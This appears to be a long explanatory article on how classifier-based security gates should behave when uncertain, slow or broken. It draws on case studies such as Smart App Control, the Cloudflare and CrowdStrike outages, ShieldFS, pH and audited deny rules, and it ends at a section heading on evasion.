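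Varying the threshold between computers gives an attacker a reason to target the most lenient one. *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Laszka and colleagues, 2016) studies a defender who sets a detection threshold for each of several interdependent computers, and an attacker who picks targets with those thresholds in mind. A test server with no valuable data of its own may still need a low threshold if its stored passwords also open the payroll database, because a missed attack on the server could then lead to the loss of the database.

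## What should happen when the classifier is unsure, slow or broken?

A blocking threshold is useful only if the classifier returns a usable score. The score may fall in a range where the model is often wrong, or it may arrive too late. The software that runs the model may also crash, or its input data may be missing. In each case, the gate still has to handle the waiting action.

A gate fails open if it allows the action when the classifier gives no usable verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the action. It fails stale if it falls back on the last model known to work or an earlier verdict for the same file. Who is harmed depends on what went wrong.

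| What went wrong | Failing open | Failing closed | Failing stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is uncertain | Unfamiliar malware runs on the user's computer | People who write or use rare software cannot run it | An older model is usually just as unsure |
| The answer is late | The first people to meet a new attack are exposed | Everyone waits for as long as the service is slow | Helps with files judged before, but not with new ones |
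| The software crashes or cannot read an update | Every attack during the outage passes this check | All legitimate work stops at once | The newest attacks pass, because the old model has not learned them |
| An input is missing or corrupted | Attacks pass, and often nobody notices | People whose data is missing cannot work | An earlier verdict on the same program may no longer be true |

### Deciding without a score

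The cost rule for thresholds also covers a gate that has no score. The best estimate of the probability of harm is then the base rate b of the actions in question. With C_FP as the cost of a false block and C_FN as the cost of a miss, failing closed is cheaper only when

b > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If one program launch in 100,000 is malicious, failing closed is the better choice only when a miss does about 100,000 times as much harm as a false block. Under the weights that Begovic and colleagues chose for their ransomware gate, failing closed is better only if more than one action in 61 is an attack. A gate that checks everything should therefore usually fail open. The case for failing closed is much stronger when a gate checks only files that already look suspicious.

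The rule counts each false block separately, but a gate that fails closed everywhere at once also blocks the workarounds people would normally use. It also assumes a constant base rate, but attackers who learn of the failure can raise it.

The harm from a miss depends on what other checks remain. Most classifiers run alongside ordinary access rules, so failing open leaves the system about as well protected as it was before the classifier. If a learned model has replaced the access rules, it has to fail closed or stale, because failing open would give everyone access to everything.

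### An uncertain score

Smart App Control, a feature of Windows 11, fails closed when its model is unsure, but it consults a rule first. It decides roughly as follows:

1. A model in Microsoft's cloud service predicts whether the program is safe. If the model is confident that it is, the program runs.
2. If the model cannot make a confident prediction, Windows looks for a valid digital signature, which identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has changed the file since. A program with a valid signature runs.
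3. Windows blocks everything else.

Microsoft's *App & browser control in the Windows Security App* summarises this as letting programs run if the model trusts them, if they have valid signatures, or both. text/plain's *Smart App Control*, a blog post by someone who works on Microsoft Defender, gives the opposite order, in which Windows consults the cloud only about unsigned files. The order makes no difference for a file the model is unsure about, because the file needs a signature either way.

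When its classifier is unsure about a program, Smart App Control relies on the program's signature instead. A signature is easy to check but less relevant to whether the program is harmful, because it shows who published the program, and a publisher can sign something harmful. Any rule that takes over when a classifier abstains makes errors of its own.

Smart App Control applies its signature rule to libraries, scripts and installers as well as the main program, so Windows may let a signed program start and then block one of its unsigned plugins. The certificate must also lead back to a public authority that Microsoft recognises. If a company signs its internal tools with its own certificate, Smart App Control treats the signatures as invalid, even on computers set to trust that certificate. Early versions didn't support signatures based on elliptic curves, a common type of cryptography,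 so they could block software that its publisher had signed properly.

These refusals mainly affect people who run unusual software. Microsoft's cloud service has records of a popular program from many computers, but none for a tool that a small firm wrote for itself. Each time a developer compiles a program, perhaps dozens of times a day, they create a file that no other computer has run.

Smart App Control starts in an evaluation mode, in which it blocks nothing while Windows checks whether the computer is a good candidate. Windows then switches the feature on or off automatically. The feature reportedly works well for most consumers but causes too much friction for developers and companies, whose computers often run unsigned or little-used code.

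Evaluation mode resembles audit mode, except that its result applies to the whole computer. It keeps false blocks rare by excluding the people who would otherwise get most of them. Those people still need protection, since the attacker in Brodzik and colleagues' scenario had taken over a developer's account.

Until April 2026, a user who switched Smart App Control off could turn it back on only by resetting or reinstalling Windows. Neowin's *This Windows 11 feature no longer requires clean-installing the system* explains that the computer could no longer be assumed safe, since anything might have run in the meantime. A single false block could therefore force a user to choose between a program and the protection. Owners of the ROG Xbox Ally, a handheld games console, faced this choice when Smart App Control blocked Armory Crate, the software that manages the console's hardware.

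The April update removed the restriction, so a user can now switch Smart App Control off to run one program and then switch it on again. Malware that runs in between can still steal or encrypt files, but Smart App Control checks code whenever Windows loads it, so it should stop unsigned and unknown malware from starting again later. Scammers can also more easily persuade someone to switch the protection off "for a minute". The change is probably still an improvement, because the old rule left people who switched the protection off after a false block unprotected for good.

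A wrong decision to allow a program matters more while Smart App Control is on, because Microsoft Defender Antivirus then runs in a hybrid mode and monitors most running programs less closely. The strict check when a program starts partly replaces that monitoring.

### A late answer

When Defender finds a suspicious file that matches no known malware, it queries Microsoft's cloud service, which applies machine learning and other automated analysis. Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* explains that if the service cannot determine whether the file is malicious, Defender locks the file and uploads a copy for further analysis. Defender does this only for files from the internet.

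The lock lasts 10 seconds by default, and administrators can extend it to a maximum of one minute. Microsoft's *Configure cloud block timeout period* describes the setting as the time to wait "before the file is allowed to run", so Defender fails open at the limit without establishing that the file is harmless.

The US Defense Department's configuration rules require the full 50 extra seconds (Tenable, *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check*). The rule is also in the February 2026 version of the guide (reproduced in STIG Viewer, *Microsoft Defender Antivirus Security Technical Implementation Guide*, 2026). Even an organisation this cautious lets the file run after a minute unless another control stops it.

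One minute is long enough to classify some files. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a new variant of the Spora ransomware that a neural network in the cloud identified within seconds. It also says that in the rare cases where the first classification is inconclusive, further analysis protects customers within minutes. If the analysis takes minutes, the file will already have been free to run on the first computer, but the verdict will protect everyone who encounters it later. The service may have become faster since 2017.

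A simple calculation shows how long a gate should wait. Holding the file for one more second costs the user c. It prevents harm only if the file is harmful, with probability p, and the verdict arrives in that second, with probability h. Waiting another second is worthwhile while

p × h × C_FN > c

Suppose that 2% of suspicious files are harmful and that a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as making the user wait one second (invented figures). Waiting another second is then worthwhile as long as the chance of getting an answer in that second is above 0.5%. If most answers arrive within a few seconds, the chance is well above 0.5% early in the wait. The few files that need minutes of analysis have almost no chance of getting an answer in, for example, the fortieth second, so a longer time limit would help only if it were long enough for that analysis to finish.

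A gate that failed closed at the limit would keep suspicious files locked until the service answered. During an outage, anyone who downloaded an unusual file would be unable to open it, even an administrator who needed it to repair the network. Failing stale would help little, because Defender queries the service about these files when it has no earlier verdict to reuse.

After failing open, Defender still has weaker checks. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) lists small machine-learning models on the computer and local analysis of what programs do. An organisation can also lose the cloud check without noticing, because block at first sight does not work if the organisation forbids Defender to send samples to Microsoft, perhaps for privacy reasons.

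### An update the software could not read

Cloudflare carries web traffic for its customers' sites, and its Bot Management system failed on 18 November 2025. The system uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. It gives each request a score from 1 to 99, where a low score means the request probably came from a bot, and customers write rules that act on the score.

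The model needs a file that lists its features, the measurements it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that builds the file listed the columns of a table without specifying a database. The change gave it access to the underlying tables in a second database, so it returned many columns more than once.

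The model normally used about 60 features. The proxy, the software that passes requests on to customers' sites, accepted at most 200 because it reserved memory for them in advance. The faulty file contained more than that.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In the new proxy, the check on the file reported an error, but the programmers had written the surrounding code as if an error could not occur. The proxy crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots then refused many legitimate visitors, while sites that didn't use it were unaffected.

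The failures began at about 11:20. Cloudflare was updating its database servers gradually, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, and sites recovered and then failed again. This looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had restored an earlier one by 14:30. All services were working normally by 17:06.

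Other Cloudflare services depended on the proxy or on Bot Management, and they failed in different directions.

| Service | How it failed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the new proxy | Closed | Visitors got error pages |
| Sites on the old proxy with rules against bots | Closed | The rules refused legitimate visitors |
| Sites on the old proxy without such rules | Open | Nothing that owners or visitors would notice |
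| Access, a login service for companies' applications | Closed | Most new logins failed, but existing sessions continued |
| Cloudflare's dashboard for customers | Closed | Most customers could not log in |
| Email Security | Open | Spam detection became less accurate, with no critical effect on customers |

The dashboard failed because its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot check, which could not load. Customers who weren't already logged in could not use the dashboard to turn off a rule that was blocking visitors.

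### The last working version first

An earlier file that worked existed throughout the outage, and engineers made the system fail stale by hand about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare has since automated this, in a programme it finished in 2026. Where possible, its systems now keep the last configuration known to work. Where that isn't possible, its engineers have reviewed each case and chosen to fail open if serving traffic with reduced functions is better than serving none, and closed otherwise.

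If Bot Management now receives a file it cannot read, it rejects the file and keeps using the old one. If the old one is unavailable, it fails open. Cloudflare doesn't explain what score customers' rules would then receive. If the score were still zero, some of those rules would continue to block visitors.

Failing stale does little harm when the old version is recent. A bot model that misses a few hours of new data is probably almost as good as the current one. After weeks the gap would be larger, and the system will keep running on the old model without raising an error, so operators need an alert when updates stop arriving.

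The method also works only if the software can detect a bad update. Microsoft's faulty spam model of April 2025 loaded correctly but misjudged mail from Gmail, so a system that rejects only unreadable files would have accepted it. To catch such a model, a vendor has to test it on a small share of traffic and compare the results with normal behaviour before sending it to everyone. Cloudflare now releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if measurements of the network's health get worse.

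### A missing value that acts as a verdict

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines a zero, like the old proxy's, as "not computed" and warns that it does not mean the request is safe or human. It does not mean the request came from a bot either, but a rule that compares numbers treats it as a score.

The effect of a zero score depended on small details of the customer's rule. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggests several rules, including one that blocks any request scoring below 30 unless it comes from a known good bot. Zero is below 30, so this rule fails closed. Another pair of rules on the same page blocks requests that score exactly 1 and gives an extra test to those that score above 1 and below 30. Zero meets neither condition, so these rules fail open. A customer could easily have chosen between them without realising that the choice also determined what would happen in an outage.

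The ransomware gate that Begovic and colleagues built also has a silent default, but in the opposite direction. It refuses a write only after a background program has turned on one of its two switches. If the background programs crash, nothing turns the switches on and every write passes, because the kernel cannot distinguish a detector that has stopped running from one that has found nothing.

The gate's two detectors give it some protection if one fails. The rules alone had an F1 score of 0.95, the model alone 0.97 and the two together 0.98, so losing one lowers F1 only slightly. But both depend on the same collector, and if it fails, neither raises an alert. A partial failure could be just as hard to notice. If the tracing tool stopped and the collector reported zero calls to every kernel function, the measurements would look like those of an idle program, which gets a low score. The team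 removed records with many missing values before training, so the model had little chance to learn what a broken collector's output looks like.

The designers could make the gate fail closed instead. The detectors would regularly signal that they were working, and a separate monitoring program would withdraw write permission if the signal stopped. But whenever a signal came late, every program in the controlled group would be unable to save files. The prototype often overloads the processor, so late signals would probably be common.

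It is safer to record "no verdict" as a separate value and write a rule for handling it. Some systems that check AI agents' commands already have such a rule, and block a command when the checking model refuses to answer. The separate value is not enough without the rule. Cloudflare's new proxy distinguished errors from results, but it crashed because nobody had written the code to handle the error.

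### When the enforcing component crashes

A fallback also needs working software to carry it out. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows devices (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike*), but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained matching rules written by its engineers, which are separate from its machine-learning models. The failure was therefore not a classifier error. But the models are part of the same program, the Falcon sensor, so a crash stops them as well.

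The rules were meant to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Their definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a particular value there, and the sensor tried to read past the end of the list, at an invalid memory address. CrowdStrike's validation program relied on the same incorrect definition, so it had approved the rule.

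Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, where an invalid memory access stops the whole computer. According to the Windows debugger's report on the crash, ordinary error handling cannot protect against this kind of fault, so an instruction such as "if anything goes wrong, allow the action" would not have helped. The sensor needed to check the length of the list before reading it, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

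In a narrow sense the gate failed closed, because a crashed computer can't run malware, but the crash also stopped every legitimate program. If more of a security product ran outside the kernel, it could crash without crashing the computer, and Windows could then apply a fallback chosen in advance. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but that much work remains.

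Both companies treated the faulty file as data and released it with less care than program code. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the sensor, but only with the rule files that exist at that time. Vendors send such files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, so an error also reaches every customer within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages and withdraws them if computers crash or false positives jump. Its customers can also decide when and where to accept them.

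### Is refusing the safe choice?

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that systems should refuse by default because a mistaken refusal is safe and people notice it quickly.

Both claims hold well for Cloudflare's login service. Every failed login ended at an error page, so nobody reached a company's application without being identified. Failing open would have let strangers in, and the resulting theft might have stayed hidden for months. The argument also supports Smart App Control, which blocks unknown programs individually while the rest of the computer keeps working.

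The case for blocking actions when the classifier fails is much weaker if blocking stops work that people depend on. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports interruptions, detected through internet measurements, to nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. Of these services, 631 (58.5%) were non-clinical or could not be categorised, and about 450 had other functions. The study measured whether services were available, not what happened to patients, so it cannot show how many people were harmed. Still, a doctor who cannot open a record may treat a patient wrongly, so availability in a hospital is itself a safety matter.

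An automated test detected Cloudflare's problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors, but the engineers needed more than two hours to find the cause, partly because the symptoms resembled an attack. A clerk who cannot open the payroll file can tell the administrator which permission is missing, but an error page from a crashed proxy gives very little information. A gate that fails open can also provide early warning, without stopping everyone's work, if it raises an alarm whenever the classifier stops responding.

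A security system that blocks everyone when it fails may also lock out the people who could repair it. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so an outage can cut its engineers off from the tools they need. Before the outage, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes around these products. Cloudflare has since built backup routes for 18 important services and given more staff access to them, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. Attackers might also try to use these routes, so the company has accepted some additional risk of a break-in in exchange for quicker repairs.

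The choice can differ by action. During an outage, a gate on a hospital's computers could keep allowing programs it had already approved and block new ones. Doctors could open their records as usual, while anyone who needed new software would have to wait or ask an administrator.

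## Can the system be designed so that a wrong verdict does less harm?

Thresholds and fallbacks determine how often a gate is wrong and in which direction. Designers can also reduce the harm of each mistake, for example by choosing a milder response than blocking. A program that runs slowly for ten seconds after a false verdict annoys its user much less than one that can no longer save files.

### Slowing a suspicious program

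*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes pH (process homeostasis), an extension to the Linux kernel. Security products at the time could already close connections or kill processes, but organisations hesitated to use these functions because a mistaken response did too much damage. Somayaji and Forrest expected false positives to persist however good the detector was, because legitimate programs keep doing new things and the same action can be maintenance or an attack, depending on who performs it. They therefore replaced one drastic response with many small ones, as a body keeps its temperature steady through constant small corrections.

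pH monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as opening a file or starting another program. It keeps a profile of normal behaviour for each program, which records the calls that have come one to five places before each call. If a program normally opens a file, checks its size and then loads it into memory, the profile contains "check" one place before "load" and "open" two places before it. A call is anomalous if it forms any pair that the profile lacks.

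The kernel counts the anomalies n among a process's last 128 calls. If there are any, it delays every call, normal or not, by

delay = 2^n × f

where f is a factor that the administrator sets and the result is in hundredths of a second. With the value of 4 used in the tests, one recent anomaly delays each call by 0.08 seconds, four by 0.64 seconds, eight by about 10 seconds and twelve by nearly three minutes. A single odd call therefore costs a program about 10 seconds in total, after which it runs normally again without anyone's help. Attacks tend to produce several anomalies close together, and the delay then grows exponentially.

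A process that starts another program gets that program's profile, so an attacker could do this to look normal again. pH can therefore also stop a process from starting new programs once its anomaly count passes a limit. Somayaji and Forrest tested both responses on three attacks that give an intruder full control of the computer.

| Attack | Anomalies | Delays only | Refusing to start new programs |
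|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the remote login service SSH | 5, across two processes | The intruder got in, but over a much slower connection | Stopped |
| Memory error in SSH | 4 | The intruder got in, but every call took 0.64 seconds longer | Stopped |
| Kernel flaw exploited through the mail program sendmail | 47 in one process | Stopped in practice by delays of at least two hours | No effect |

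Refusing to start programs did nothing against the sendmail attack, because sendmail itself never started the intruder's program. So each response worked against an attack that the other missed, although three attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate.

Monitoring alone made compiling the kernel about 4% slower and searching the whole file system about 10% slower, but the delays caused more trouble. Small programs such as a desktop clock and a battery monitor make many repetitive calls, so pH soon treated their profiles as complete. It then slowed them down when the user moved a window and their behaviour changed. When pH delayed the X server, which controls the display, the user's entire session could freeze because other programs were waiting for it.

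The web browser Netscape and the text editor Emacs behaved so variably that pH tended never to complete their profiles. As a result, it neither delayed nor protected them.

Delaying ransomware limits how much data it can encrypt before someone intervenes. With four recent anomalies, a program that writes 4 kilobytes per call could write at most about 22 megabytes an hour. A program that writes a megabyte per call could write more than 5 gigabytes an hour, because pH delays each call by the same amount however much data it carries. Somayaji and Forrest suggested killing any process that had been delayed for 30 minutes or more.

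Later work applies the idea to files. *GuardFS* (von der Assen et al., 2025) describes a file system that, according to Begovic and colleagues, can delay suspicious file access, obfuscate it or only monitor it.

### Keeping a copy and undoing the damage

A delay does not restore what a program has already changed. Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues (2016), in *ShieldFS*, described a Windows driver that keeps copies so that it can undo an attack:

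1. When a program first opens a file to change or delete it, ShieldFS copies the file to a storage area that ordinary programs cannot modify.
2. The program changes the original while classifiers examine its activity, including how many folders it lists, how many files it renames and how random its data looks.
3. If the classifiers find the program harmless, ShieldFS schedules the copies for deletion. If they find it malicious, ShieldFS suspends it and restores the files it changed.

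This largely solves the problem of a new program's first writes, which a behaviour-based gate has to allow because it has too little information about the program, by making those writes provisional.

Continella and colleagues trained ShieldFS's classifiers on ransomware and on about a month of normal activity from 11 volunteers' computers. They then ran 305 new ransomware samples, which damaged 97,256 files. The classifiers detected 298 samples (97.7%) and missed seven, each of which had encrypted fewer than 30 files. ShieldFS still had copies of those files, and no file in the test was permanently lost.

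The copies also let the designer require more evidence before suspending a program. In cross-validation tests of ShieldFS, suspending a program after one suspicious verdict flagged 0.21% of legitimate processes. Requiring three suspicious verdicts in a row reduced this to 0.04% and still caught all 383 ransomware samples. Requiring six removed the false positives but missed one sample, and ShieldFS needed almost four times as much file activity to reach a verdict. Without the copies, the ransomware would have permanently destroyed files during that extra time.

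Continella and colleagues estimated that file operations took 26% longer on average with ShieldFS during normal use. On a computer with a hard disk, ShieldFS added 1.8 to 3.8 times the normal duration to opening and writing a file it had not yet copied. Keeping copies for three hours used up to 14.7 gigabytes of storage, although the average on every computer was below one gigabyte.

*Redemption*, by Kharraz and Kirda, reverses this arrangement. It leaves the original file alone and redirects a program's changes to a protected area, then applies them to the original once the activity appears harmless. Twelve ordinary applications took 2.6% longer on average, and none took more than 6% longer. Creating or rewriting large numbers of files was 7–9% slower, so Kharraz and Kirda advise against using it to compile large software projects. Part of the gap between ShieldFS's 26% and Redemption's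 2.6% arises because the first figure covers only file operations and the second covers whole tasks.

Undoing changes reduces the harm from misses, but it can increase the harm from false positives. One of ShieldFS's two false positives was the programming tool Visual Studio, which had written 175 files of very random-looking data. A gate that only blocked further writes would have left those files in place, but one that also undid changes could have removed a whole session of a developer's work. A safer system would also keep the suspected program's version of the files until someone has confirmed the verdict.

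Copies also protect only data on the computer. ShieldFS cannot retrieve a stolen document or an email that has already been sent. A designer who relies on restoring copies therefore needs stricter checks on actions that send data out.

### Holding an item for review

Quarantine is a similar compromise for files and messages, because a person can release an item after a false verdict.

The harm from a false quarantine depends on how soon someone releases the item. Microsoft eventually delivered the business mail that its service wrongly quarantined in February 2026, but a week's delay can make an invoice overdue. If nobody reviews quarantined items, they remain blocked.

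### Asking the user

Redemption gives the final decision to the user. When a program's score exceeds 0.12, the system suspends it and shows an alert at the top of the screen, where the user can confirm or deny the operation. The low threshold makes sense because the user can usually correct a false alert with one click.

Asking the user also provides information that the model lacks, because the user knows whether she has just told a program to encrypt a folder. The encryption tool AxCrypt scored between 0.31 and 0.75, and the ransomware used for training scored between 0.31 and 0.79, so no threshold could separate them.

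Kharraz and Kirda tested this with 28 volunteers from their university. When the volunteers encrypted a folder with AxCrypt, 26 confirmed the operation and two denied it, which stopped their work. Later, when ransomware started while they were searching the web, all 28 noticed the alert and none allowed the program to continue.

Warnings probably work less well in everyday use than in this test. The volunteers knew they were testing a security tool and saw only two alerts, whereas people who see an alert every day may start to confirm without reading. The ransomware also appeared while the volunteers were doing something unrelated. If it had posed as a document viewer that they had just opened, the alert would have fitted what they were doing.

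The volunteers also said they could not verify the operation and were unsure why the alert had appeared. Denying the operation when unsure stopped the ransomware, but the same response could stop a scheduled backup that the user did not start.

### Asking for more proof at login

A login classifier can score each attempt by signs such as a new device or an unusual country. Above a certain score, the system asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, instead of relying on the score alone. The real owner can usually provide this proof, but someone who has only stolen the password cannot.

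The cost rule for thresholds shows what this adds. C_FP and C_FN are again the costs of a false block and a miss, and c is the cost of the extra step to a legitimate user. Let q be the share of legitimate users who fail the step, and r the share of attackers who pass it. If an attempt is an attack with probability p, asking for the code has an expected cost of

p × r × C_FN + (1 − p) × (c + q × C_FP)

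Suppose that a missed attack does 50 units of harm, a false block 1 and a request for a code 0.02, and that 1% of legitimate users fail the code check and 10% of attackers pass it (invented figures). If the system could only allow or block, it should block when the probability of an attack is above about 2%. If it can also ask for a code, it should do so when the probability is between about 0.07% and 16%, and block only above 16%.

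The system then locks out far fewer legitimate users, but many more have to enter a code. The result also depends heavily on q, the rate at which legitimate users fail the code check. A person who has lost her phone fails every time, so the average of 1% includes a few people whom the system blocks completely.

### A fixed rule that overrules the model

Unlike all these responses, hard-deny rules do not depend on the classifier detecting something. In Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's design for access requests, a small program applies these rules after the classifier runs and leaves the classifier's other decisions unchanged.

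The measured effect matched that description on two policies based on real cases, one for an electronic-document system and one for managing a workforce. The classifier alone granted 41% of the requests on the first policy's list and 21% of those on the second's. With the fixed rules added, the system granted none of them and refused exactly as many legitimate requests as before.

This works only if the list is correct and the program has complete and accurate information about the request. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested the second condition on a policy they had written themselves. When some facts about the requests were missing, the rules failed to recognise 60% of the requests they should have refused. The system then granted about 3% of the listed requests with a normally functioning classifier, and 60% with one that approved everything. As in Cloudflare's outage, the problem is that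 a missing value can look like a harmless one.

### Why hand-written deny rules were wrong

A handwritten list may be wrong. In Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's audit of five public access policies, one researcher transcribed deny rules from explicit restrictions, and most of those rules blocked something the policy permits.

Three language models also worked from the policies' written explanations, without seeing the formal rules that determine who may do what, as a check that the mistakes were not peculiar to one person. Only two of the five policies contain explicit restrictions, so the table's error rates come from those two. The last two columns show how much legitimate access each writer's complete set of rules would have blocked.

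| Writer of the rules | Rules from explicit restrictions that were wrong | Access withheld, document system | Access withheld, workforce system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers | 16 of 23 (70%) | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (58%) | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (66%) | 70% | 78% |

The faulty rules usually matched one sentence of the policy but left out a permission granted elsewhere in it. For example, one sentence in the document policy lets only a bank's sales department view invoices, but another rule lets the bank's auditors read them. A hard-deny rule based on the first sentence locks the auditors out. All four writers made this mistake.

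The researchers traced 137,454 wrongly blocked requests to the rules that permitted them. The rule the writer had been transcribing permitted only 3.4% of them, and 86% were permitted only by rules in other subsections. Limiting each hard-deny rule to the organisation named in its section heading repaired only 11 of the 79 faulty rules. The word "only" in a sentence usually applied to a subsection, and the policies' data had no attribute that a rule could use to identify subsections.

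These mistakes are hard to notice in use because the trusted part of the system issues the refusal, which looks from outside like one from a strict classifier. A test that counts only improper access would even score the faulty list as an improvement. On the document policy, the unchecked rules cut the share of improper requests granted from 30% to 8%, but they also blocked more than half of the legitimate access.

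### Checking every request

The remedy is to check each rule against every possible request before using it, and to narrow or drop any rule that blocks something the policy grants. All 55 checks in the audit took about a tenth of a second on a laptop processor from 2014. The rules that passed blocked no legitimate access.

Testing a rule on a random sample of requests would not be enough. If the rule wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 51% chance of missing all 400.

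The check also has to confirm that a rule blocks something. Of 113 rules the language models wrote, 12 matched no request. One of them restricted registered private receivers of documents, but every private receiver in the data was unregistered. Such a rule passes the first check easily, and an administrator would believe it protects something.

The researchers in the audit knew the right answer for every request, which many organisations do not. An organisation with a complete and correct formal policy could enforce it directly and might not need a classifier. One that uses a classifier because its policy exists only as logs and habits can check deny rules only against past requests known to be legitimate. This would catch a rule that locks out the auditors if an auditor opened an invoice during the period the logs cover.

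The error rates may not apply to other organisations, because they come from two policies and three of the four writers were models from one company. The mechanism is more general, so anyone who turns a sentence with "only" into an absolute prohibition should look for exceptions elsewhere in the document.

### Narrow exemptions and confinement

An allowlist is a fixed rule that lets an action through whatever score the classifier gives it. It prevents false blocks of known programs, but broader entries are riskier. If a program is exempt everywhere, anyone who can run it, including an attacker, can use it without being blocked by the classifier.

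Begovic and colleagues reduce this danger by limiting each exemption in their Linux ransomware gate to a specific user, program, folder and file type. SELinux enforces these limits, so an attacker cannot get around them by changing the program's settings. The team assumes that the attacker lacks the right to administer SELinux, which would let them rewrite the exemptions.

Even narrow exemptions leave gaps for attackers to look for. ShieldFS exempts folders where applications keep temporary files, because constantly copying those files would slow the computer for little benefit. Ransomware could move the user's documents into such a folder and encrypt them there. If a program moves files into an exempt folder it has never used before, ShieldFS therefore copies the files first and treats the program as suspicious. An administrator can apply the same idea elsewhere by recording each use of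 an exemption and setting a date for the exemption to end.

Restricting which processes a gate can block limits the harm from a false verdict. Begovic and colleagues' gate can block only processes in one SELinux domain, so a false verdict cannot stop a payroll database that runs outside that domain.

A false verdict still affects every program inside the domain. A designer could reduce this effect by creating several domains, for instance one for downloaded programs and one for developers' tools, each with its own switches. The compiler would then keep working if the gate falsely blocked an unpacking tool. However, the policy would be larger and need more maintenance, and ransomware running in two domains could continue in one after the gate had blocked the other.

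### Audit mode

An organisation can also find many false blocks before they do harm by first running the gate in audit mode, where it only records what it would have blocked. Kharraz and Kirda ran Redemption this way on five computers for two seven-day periods. They used the first period to model legitimate behaviour and set the threshold, then tested both on activity from the second. The false-positive rate in the test was 0.8%, compared with 0.5% on the data used to choose the threshold.

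The log records which programs would have been blocked, how often and at what score. Smart App Control's evaluation mode uses similar information to determine whether the feature turns on. But a log covers only certain computers over a certain period. When Continella and colleagues tested ShieldFS on each of eleven volunteers' computers after training it on the other ten, nine computers had no false positives, while the other two had rates of 0.27% and 0.15%. A trial on only a few of those nine would have found no false positives.

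A trial can also easily miss rare events. Visual Studio triggered ShieldFS in one of 32 recorded sessions. If each session has a 1 in 32 chance of triggering it, a ten-session trial has a 73% chance of missing the problem. A tax program that runs once a year will probably not appear in a trial at all.

Audit mode also has limits that a longer trial does not remove:

- It does not show what a program does after a refusal. When pH refused to let the SSH attack start a program, the attack code retried in an endless loop and produced three new anomalies each time. A legitimate program that retries a refused write could raise its own score in the same way.
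- It may understate how far a block reaches. The log for Begovic and colleagues' gate would name the program that scored above the threshold, but not the other programs in the domain that would have lost write access with it.
- It says little about misses. Real attacks are rare, nobody labels those that the classifier overlooks, and attackers have no reason to adapt to a gate that does not block.

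Attacks also succeed during the trial unless something else stops them. An organisation replacing an older model can avoid this by letting the old model keep blocking while the new one only records its verdicts.

### When the trial data is also the training data

Some blocking systems build their rules from live traffic during a trial period, so they can learn to allow an attack from that period as normal. *WAPP* (2026) studies this problem in web application firewalls, which filter requests to a website. It describes a system that learns what legitimate input looks like in each form field and blocks everything else.

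Rules learned from unfiltered traffic to the username field of a test application began to admit attacks when only 0.2% of the requests were malicious, and failed badly at 0.5%. On another test set, first filtering the traffic by signs such as the number of different sources raised a measure of resistance to such poisoning from 53% to 90%. Because this resistance is incomplete, an organisation still has to check the rules before using them.

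The system gives each candidate rule a confidence score, then replays legitimate requests and attacks through the firewall. The replay proved necessary because the score mainly reflected how much evidence supported a rule, and a well-supported rule could still be unsafe. However, the replay sets were small. *WAPP* sets a 5% limit on false blocks, but some of its tests used only 50 legitimate values per page. Even if all 50 pass, the true false-block rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

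### Releasing in stages

After audit mode, a vendor or administrator can switch on blocking for a small group and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Unlike audit mode, this shows what happens when programs are refused, including failed backups and help desk calls.

With a larger first group, a vendor can detect wrong blocks of rarer programs. Suppose it first sends a new model to 10,000 of the million computers it protects. If the model wrongly blocks a program installed on one computer in 1,000, about ten computers in the group will have that program. If the program is on one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none will. The group should also resemble the remaining users. A company's own IT department is a convenient first group, but its staff may never open the accounting software.

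A staged release reveals extra false blocks much sooner than extra misses. Suppose each of the 10,000 computers starts 100 programs a day, ten of the million launches are attacks, and the old model wrongly blocks one legitimate launch in 100,000. The group then has about ten false blocks a day, and an increase to 20 would be noticeable within a day or two. If the new model catches 90% of attacks instead of 99%, misses rise from one every ten days to one a day, and the vendor may not hear of any of them. The vendor has to replay stored attacks to find such a loss, and those include only attacks it already knows.

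While the vendor observes the first group, everyone else keeps the older model, which may miss a new attack. The vendor can shorten this period by sending the new model to everyone in alert-only mode while the old model continues to block. The vendor can then enable blocking group by group, starting with actions that are easy to undo.

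## How do attackers evade the classifier or turn it against its owner?

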